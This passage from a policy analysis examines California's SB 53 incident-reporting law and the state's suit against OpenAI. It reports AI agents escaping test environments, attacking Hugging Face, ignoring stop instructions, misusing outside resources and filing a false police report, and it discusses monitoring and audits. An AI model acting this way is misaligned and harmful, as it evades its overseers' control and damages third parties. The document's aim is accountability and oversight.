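| Access to Georgia's vote-count data behind a paywall | Doubtful | Data that anyone can buy is hardly confidential |
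| False report to the Philadelphia police | No | The model did not need to bypass any controls |
| Administrator-level access to OpenAI's own critical systems | No | OpenAI is not a third party |

OpenAI's second proposal covers the last of these, but not the false police report, which could waste detectives' time or put an innocent person under suspicion. The definition seems to have been based on the attack that prompted it. Gaps in definitions are commonly fixed this way, and the fix tends not to cover the next kind of case.

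OpenAI's proposal, as worded, also concerns monitoring. A developer could monitor its models closely, find an incident and still have no duty to report it to the state, unless legislators also changed the definition of a critical safety incident. Monitoring would have helped in July, when OpenAI apparently failed to notice its own agents' attack, but it would not by itself give a regulator the information that SB 53 was meant to produce.

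OpenAI's voluntary framework for disclosing incidents sets a much lower threshold than SB 53. The company published it on 16 September and said that it would err on the side of transparency "even when significance is uncertain", according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*. But OpenAI can change the threshold and decides for itself when it applies.

### California's suit

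On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. Reuters called it the first suit by a state over the cyberattacks. In its announcement, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), the California Attorney General's Office accuses the company of knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

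According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, the suit makes two claims. One is under California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The other is for public nuisance, an old legal category for conduct that harms a whole community or a considerable number of people. Both claims rely on the kind of standard that SB 53's drafters partly replaced with numbers.

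The first claim is largely about what OpenAI told people. The state alleges that the company promised robust monitoring and secure test environments, then failed to follow its own internal policies. It also alleges that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped and were misusing other organisations' resources. On the nuisance claim, IBTimes UK reports that California argues unsafe testing has too little social value to justify the danger it poses to companies, public bodies and internet users.

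The complaint's best-known claim is that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Attorney General Rob Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents", in a statement quoted by CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. IBTimes UK points out that these are losses of control that the company reported, and that nobody has confirmed 80 cyberattacks, although Bonta's wording could suggest 80 similar attacks.

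The figure's seriousness depends on what OpenAI counted. If an agent ignored an instruction to stop but halted a minute later, the incident might be a loss of control under the EU's definition but would be only a Deviation on the three-band scale. The private suit refers to reports that companies were investigating thousands of autonomous cyberattacks and similar events. Both figures could be accurate, because they cover different companies and may be based on different definitions.

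According to NPR, the state's figure is higher than what OpenAI had disclosed publicly. This is awkward for OpenAI because it had promised to disclose even uncertain cases, though it had said in October that it was still reviewing its models' activity. Some of the 80 cases may also have been trivial. The state says it can't tell, because OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages.

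OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He said the company had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and engaged constructively with the Attorney General's office, and would continue to do so. If OpenAI misled its customers, it is not much of a defence that other companies have the same problem. That fact is more relevant to the nuisance claim, because if testing capable agents with imperfect safeguards is a public nuisance, several companies may be creating one.

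The complaint's caption cites the Unfair Competition Law and the nuisance statute but not SB 53, and neither of the two claims that IBTimes UK describes is brought under SB 53. SB 53 could still support the case, since the Unfair Competition Law covers "unlawful" practices and lets a plaintiff rely on a breach of another statute. The allegation that OpenAI ignored its own policies resembles a breach of SB 53's duty to follow a published framework, although the internal policies and the published framework may be different documents.

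California may have had practical reasons to rely on older law. SB 53's provisions mostly concern catastrophic risk, so the state would have had to show that OpenAI's statements or failures were connected to such a risk. Under the Unfair Competition Law, it can argue that OpenAI misled people about its testing without proving that anyone could have died.

The financial penalties under the older law are modest. The state seeks $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court treated each of 80 losses of control as one violation by both named OpenAI entities, the total would be:

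80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000

The total could be far larger if a court counted every customer who received a misleading statement. The other remedies probably matter more to OpenAI. California wants the court to order the company to change how it tests its models and to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct.

### How much notice OpenAI had

This gives some support to people who prefer broad standards. The nuisance statute's drafters did not have AI agents in mind, yet the state could invoke it within about four months of an attack that apparently fell outside a definition less than a year old. A broad standard is less likely to become outdated because a court applies it to the facts after the event.

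Vague definitions give defendants less warning of what the law requires, though how much less depends on the claim. OpenAI can't reasonably claim it didn't know its public statements had to be true, since it chose what to say about its test environments and could have checked. It had much less notice of how isolated those environments had to be, or how closely it had to watch its agents, to keep its testing from becoming a nuisance. No statute set a standard for either, so a judge who weighs harm against social value would in effect set one after the fact.

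Bonta answers that the rule is simple: "don't build or test things that can hurt people without proper safeguards". An engineer can't tell from this rule which safeguards are proper, though most people would agree with it. OpenAI might still have had an escape even if it had spent ten times as much on isolation. A challenge based on vagueness alone would probably fail, but the uncertainty is still a burden for a developer trying to comply.

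The state also argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable", citing OpenAI's own warnings about AI-powered cyberattacks over nearly a decade. OpenAI and Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, both called the incident unprecedented. Both claims can be true, because people can foresee an event before anything like it has happened.

Besides the company's warnings, the complaint cites a research report in which OpenAI found that more capable models are harder to supervise. If candid research becomes evidence against the company that publishes it, its lawyers will advise it to publish less. The same incentive favours vague safety frameworks. But ambiguity that helps a company under SB 53 may hurt it under older consumer protection law, because a promise with two readings can mislead customers if most of them take the more reassuring one.

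People who want much larger changes can also use broad standards. Four days before California sued, four advocacy groups brought the private suit under the same Unfair Competition Law against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. They want to halt further development, according to LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). Whatever the merits of a halt, the groups are asking a court to decide on one under a law about unfair business practices, which shows how broadly such a standard can be invoked. SB 53 avoids that problem by defining its terms narrowly.

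A lawsuit also can't easily replace an incident report. SB 53 gives a developer 15 days from discovery to report a qualifying incident. In this case, the Attorney General had to issue subpoenas, and four months after the attack he was still complaining that he did not know how many incidents there had been. Older laws may eventually allow California to punish what SB 53 missed, but they have been slow to produce information.

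### Proposals for carrying out SB 53

Ziosi and colleagues published their Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53 six days before California's suit. They argue that the state's early choices will shape how it manages AI risks for years. Two of those choices, how detailed companies' frameworks should be and how officials should triage incident information, correspond closely to the two failures here. They also want California to strengthen the system of outside testing and assessment. Contributors to the report have since joined Anthropic and OpenAI, which the law covers, and California's Office of Emergency Services, which helps administer it.

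More detail would not necessarily have prevented the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute. OpenAI's framework was already detailed enough for a duty to conflict with the explanation beside it, and a longer document would have more places where that could happen. A better remedy might be to require each duty to include all its conditions in the same sentence. The state could also apply a company's clarification only to models released after the company publishes it. OpenAI could then still have adopted its reading, but not for GPT-5.3-Codex, whose release depended on it.

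Triage matters because a wider definition will bring in many more reports. If legislators required a full report on every loss of control, OpenAI alone would have had to write more than 80. They could instead require a short log entry for each one, and a full report only when a model gains access to a system outside the company without permission. The Hugging Face attack and the imagined intrusion at the small water utility would both need full reports. If an agent ignored an instruction but stayed inside its test environment, a log entry would be enough.

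Engineers can usually tell whether a model entered someone else's system more easily than whether a catastrophic risk has materially increased. "Loss of control" would still be vague at the lower level, so companies would count it differently and their totals would be hard to compare, but an unnecessary log entry takes little work. The false police report would also need only a log entry, unless legislators added a trigger for harm to people outside the company.

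All of this still depends on a developer noticing what its agents have done. Reuters reports that AI companies have often disclosed such incidents weeks or months later, in some cases only after independent researchers found them. Some members of Congress support a bill that would require independent security audits of the most powerful models. An auditor could examine a test environment before anything escaped, without first deciding what counts as an incident.
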